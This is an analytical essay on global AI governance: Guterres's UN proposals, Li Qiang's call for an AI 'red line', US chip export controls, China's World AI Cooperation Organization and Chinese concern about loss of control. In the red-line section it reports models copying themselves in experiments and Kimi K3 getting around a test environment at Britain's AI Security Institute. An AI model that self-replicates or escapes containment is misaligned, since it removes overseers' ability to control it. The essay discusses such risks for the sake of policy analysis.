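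He set out four priorities there: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency. IISD, a think tank that follows UN meetings, listed human rights as "red lines". Johnson's *From AI to 'killer robots'* quotes Guterres as saying that in justice, healthcare and policing "machines can inform, but humans must decide". He proposed a pledge under which companies would test for risks to children in any AI system that children can use, with independent oversight. He also asked companies to publish their systems' carbon, water and land footprints. He announced that more than 20 countries supported a network to help other countries build AI skills.

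These were mostly Guterres's own proposals, and the two days produced no binding rules. The Dialogue's clearest achievement was attendance. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined any discussion on AI. Their attendance matters for his argument about fairness, since groups such as the G7 make their plans without most of the world. It does less for safety, because few of those 111 countries have companies that build advanced models. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

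### The call of November 2026

Guterres again paired climate change with AI at Davos in January 2025. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 he spoke of "three existential threats", adding inequality, and warned that voluntary pauses in AI development would not work if nobody could verify them. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in that month's General Debate, compared with five speeches four years earlier. His 2024 complaint that everyone discussed the problem without solving it was even more apt by then.

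The Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common international standards for measuring what AI models can do, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for systems that let states evaluate the models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same meeting that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". By then, the heads of two large American AI companies were closer to Guterres on global governance than their own government was.

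On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models, as well as help for countries that cannot do this alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted member states to develop it within a year.

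He took the plan to the Security Council the next day. He said countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and work towards a framework with "credible and independent oversight". He also said companies must answer for what they build, as the makers of aircraft and medicines do, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

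At Davos in 2024, Guterres had asked governments to develop risk-management frameworks with the companies. He now wanted a common framework for all countries, with outsiders checking the companies' work. He had not mentioned military AI at Davos, but now repeated his call for a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In Geneva the week before, about 100 countries had pushed unsuccessfully for negotiations on such an agreement, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

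The proposed framework is still much weaker than arms control. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," said Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Gill described it as something countries could use to build their own safety systems, so oversight would depend on each government's willingness to apply it. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat to Barbados, which suggests it was still prepared to listen. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor will have to win US support.

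## Li Qiang: human control, a red line and no rival camps

Any worldwide framework for AI would need China's agreement as much as America's. At Davos in 2024, Li Qiang called for a "red line" in AI development that every country would respect, but he did not explain what it was.

### The reply to Schwab

Li made these remarks after his address, when Klaus Schwab asked what role China would play in the global governance of AI, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI. Business Recorder, a Pakistani newspaper, instead reported that he called for a red line "in a speech". None of Li's five proposals was about AI, though such reports could easily lead a reader to think it was a main part of China's message to Davos.

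Li replied that people loved ChatGPT but that it had also caused surprise and fear. "Like other technologies, AI is a double-edged sword," he said, in Whiting's account. It could drive industry and science forward but also posed risks to security and ethics. Caixin's *China Premier Says Humans Must Control Machines in AI Development* (2024) reported his view that humans had to control the machines and not the other way round. Li said AI should benefit "the overwhelming majority of mankind", with priority for the interests of developing countries. He also wanted countries to work together without "camp-based division or confrontation". Chinese officials often use the word "camp" for alliances that line up behind a great power, usually the United States.

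Li pointed to Shanghai as evidence of what China was already doing. The city hosts the annual World AI Conference and has expert committees on AI strategy and AI ethics. AI Safety in China noted that the committees dated from 2019 and 2022 and that Li had announced no new policy. He had led the city from 2017 to 2022, so he may have chosen examples he knew, though they were small for a global question.

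Schwab also asked about the multilateral system. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Li replied that China does not walk away from agreements, pull out of organisations or ask other countries to pick sides. He did not name any country that does these things.

### The American controls on chips

Li's call for cooperation without camps is easier to understand alongside his proposal that countries should not use science to "restrict or contain" others. In *Special Address by H.E. Li Qiang* (2024), he also asked governments to break the barriers that stop "factors of innovation" from moving freely. He did not mention computer chips, the most important example at the time.

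Companies train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips working together. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. It also claimed authority over many chips made abroad with American technology, so a Chinese company could not avoid the rule by ordering them from a factory in Taiwan. Japan and the Netherlands, which make essential chipmaking machines, introduced restrictions in 2023.

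Nvidia responded by making versions of its chips for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800, that stayed within the limits because they exchanged data with other chips more slowly. In October 2023, three months before Davos, the Commerce Department rewrote the limits to cover these chips, but some had already reached China. The Chinese company DeepSeek later used about 2,000 H800s to train the model that made it famous.

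The American government justified its chip export controls on the grounds that the same chips can train models for weapons, surveillance and code-breaking. Li's principle that science should benefit all of humanity does not address this concern, since a country can share medical research and still refuse to equip a rival's army. But the controls also hold back Chinese companies with no military business, and American officials have spoken openly of keeping a lead in AI. China had also introduced export controls in 2023, on gallium, germanium and graphite, and von der Leyen complained about them the day Li spoke.

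The US has since partly relaxed the controls. In December 2025 Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the H800, to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Taking a share of the sales is hard to reconcile with calling the chip too dangerous to export, so the decision gave some support to the Chinese complaint that the controls were about commerce as well as security.

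### What a red line would need

A red line works only if people know what it forbids, somebody can detect when a developer crosses it, and crossing it has consequences. Li offered none of these. He was answering a question on stage, so detailed rules were not to be expected, but he gave no example of something AI must never do.

Much work remains even after everyone agrees on a principle, such as banning AI that copies itself without permission. Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, proposed such a ban at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. They wrote that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

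The first difficulty is the word "able". In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that a Meta model had copied itself in 50% of trials and a model from the Chinese company Alibaba in 90%. The researchers had told the models to do it and given them software tools, and the copies ran on the same computer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a model would do this unprompted or could spread across the internet. But a ban on the ability would have outlawed both models, which anyone could download, while a ban on the act would have left them legal until one copied itself outside an experiment, when it might be too late to stop.

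The act also needs a careful definition, because a model is a set of files that companies copy between data centres every day. The rule would have to cover only copies that the model starts on its own and specify whose permission counts. If a user asks an AI agent to back up a server that happens to hold the agent's own files, the agent copies itself with permission of a sort.

Detection is harder still. A company or a government laboratory can test a model in a closed environment before release, but this works only if the environment contains the model. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report. After release, cloud companies could look for large unexplained file transfers. Nobody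 can do this for an open-weight model, which users download and run on their own machines. Chinese companies specialise in such models. Their share of worldwide downloads of open models reached 17.1% over a year, ahead of the American share of 15.8%, according to a study cited in Phoenix AI Research Institute's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). China's policy of openness would therefore conflict with a red line on self-copying.

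A government can punish a company at home by fining it or ordering it to withdraw a model. The most obvious penalty for a country would be to cut off its supply of chips, a measure China objects to. China would probably accept such a penalty only if an international body decided on it and the United States faced the same risk.

### From the 2023 initiative to the 2025 action plan

Most of Li's reply repeated existing policy, and the red line seems to have been his main addition. Xi Jinping had launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, a day after the American government announced its tighter chip rules. In the initiative, China called for AI to stay under human control, for tests based on the level of risk and for a stronger voice for developing countries. It opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and supported talks within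 the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

He did not build on it in his next big speech on AI, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 4 July 2024, at least according to the official summary, *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). He asked for free trade in equipment, cross-border data flows, cheap AI services for small firms and the public, and an international mechanism open to all countries. The first request was again most likely about chips. By then the UN General Assembly had unanimously adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries develop AI skills and infrastructure.

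The nearest thing to an agreed red line came from talks with the United States. On 16 November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden met in Peru and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials had publicly asked China for this commitment that May, after the United States, Britain and France had made it themselves. Unlike Li, the two presidents named a specific act. But they did not agree on inspections or penalties, and the statement does not cover AI that detects missile launches or advises commanders, where a mistake could also start a war. The commitment works mainly because neither government wants a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

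Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, represented China at Davos in January 2025 and, like Li, discussed AI governance in answer to a question. He compared it to driving on a motorway, where nobody can confidently accelerate without good brakes. He warned that uncontrolled competition between countries would bring on a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore, according to a transcript from Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Ding wanted the UN to have the central role in making "strong and effective rules", as it had in nuclear and biological security. Guterres had asked for something similar a year earlier.

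Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, at the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025, and the conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, Geopolitechs reported. The plan supported the scientific panel and dialogue that the UN was about to create. The timing helped China, because Trump had just published a strategy for American dominance in AI that promised to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", as Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025) noted.

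### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. Guterres attended the ceremony, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

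Xi spoke at the conference the next day, his first appearance there in person. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) said that "AI development should not be a solo performance by a single country." He promised that over the next five years China would provide developing countries with 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. Yicai's *事关人工智能，国家发展改革委，最新发布* (2026) reported that his government published a plan the same day to offer them affordable computing power and help in building on open-source models. According to Global Issues' *AI must be shaped by 'all of humanity'* (2026), Guterres told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table" and that China was among more than 20 countries to have nominated centres for a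 UN network on AI skills.

The organisation is not yet running. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first country to ratify it. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said the organisation had 38 founding members and that China was still working to get it into operation, with a focus on practical cooperation and skills for developing countries, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). Its official aims include global governance and safe AI, but it looks much more like a development agency than a body that could enforce a red line.

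It also fits awkwardly with Li's objection to camps. The organisation stands outside the UN, has its headquarters in China and does not include the United States, although any country may join and members promise to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments published by DigiChina, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China called it a counterweight to Western-led bodies and doubted that it would gain real traction unless a broader range of countries signed up.

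### China's limits on AI at home

China has already written enforceable limits on AI. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, ban services offered to the public from producing content such as incitement to overthrow the state. A technical standard from February 2024 describes how companies should check their services. They need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

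| Limit | Forbidden act | How to detect it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's red line, January 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Xi and Biden on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Letting AI decide to use them | None agreed | None agreed |
| China's rules on generative AI, August 2023 | Producing banned content | Tests, registration and inspections | Warnings, correction orders or suspension |

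The government has been less exact about losing control of AI. In September 2024, experts working under China's internet regulator published a safety framework in which they did not rule out that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The Straits Times reported that no such framework had included this scenario before. A new version a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Both versions were non-binding guidance.

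In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which act with less supervision than chatbots. The agencies asked developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and said users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions, which is a form of human control that companies can design for. But China does not appear to have officially defined the kind of red line Li called for by naming a capability or act that no developer may allow.

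A national law on AI could do it, but China still has none, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported in November. The State Council, which Li heads, included a draft AI law in its 2023 and 2024 plans. In May 2026 it promised to speed up comprehensive legislation, but the national legislature listed AI only among projects it might consider if they were ready, according to Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026).

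On 3 November China's economic planning agency again promised faster legislation, and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Wang Ruomeng, an official there, said developers would have to disclose risks, incidents and security flaws. Wang also promised transition periods and "sandboxes", where companies can test products under supervision with more freedom than usual, according to the Phoenix AI Research Institute. This concern for companies' costs resembles the EU's reasons for postponing parts of the AI Act, but the EU had already passed its law.

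### Concern about safety or a bid for support

In January 2024 the evidence favoured reading Li's remarks as diplomacy aimed at developing countries and American export controls, rather than as a sincere warning. His points about camps and developing countries matched an existing policy and a real grievance, but he did not say what the red line would prohibit. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consulting firm, told DigiChina that Chinese decision-makers had treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant, low priority while those models lagged behind. But AI Safety in China reported that a think tank under China's industry ministry had discussed loss of control in a white paper the month before Davos, so the idea was already circulating near the government.

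The evidence that this concern is real has grown since. The agent guidelines are instructions to Chinese companies, so they were probably not written to impress foreign governments. Li raised the subject again in June 2026 at "Summer Davos", the WEF's yearly meeting in China, warning of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid losing control*. In Shanghai a month later, Xi said that AI must always be under human control and called for measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, thought this was Xi's first known mention of the risk specifically for AI. She was not convinced that he meant the same danger as Western safety researchers, because "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control or less reliance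 on foreign technology.

In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned more explicitly of an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid jump in AI's abilities. It said AI might then pursue aims that people never intended and even endanger humanity's survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought no Chinese outlet of such authority had used stronger words about existential risk. The essay did not call for slower development, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

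The diplomatic aims remain. In the passage of his speech where he discussed human control, Xi also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which restates the old complaint about export controls. Schaefer also saw China's open-source models as a chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. A government can fear that AI will escape control and still want more chips and customers, just as American leaders can worry about AI and still want to win.

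Talks with Washington are a better test of China's intentions than speeches in Shanghai. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi again in Shenzhen, Trump said that they would do some "joint guardrails", and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders also wanted people to keep a role in military decisions. The Chinese government's short account of the talks added little, as jacquesthibs noted. The incident channel could still supply part of what Li's red line lacked. Each country could learn when something had gone wrong in the other, provided both governments are willing to report their own companies' failures.
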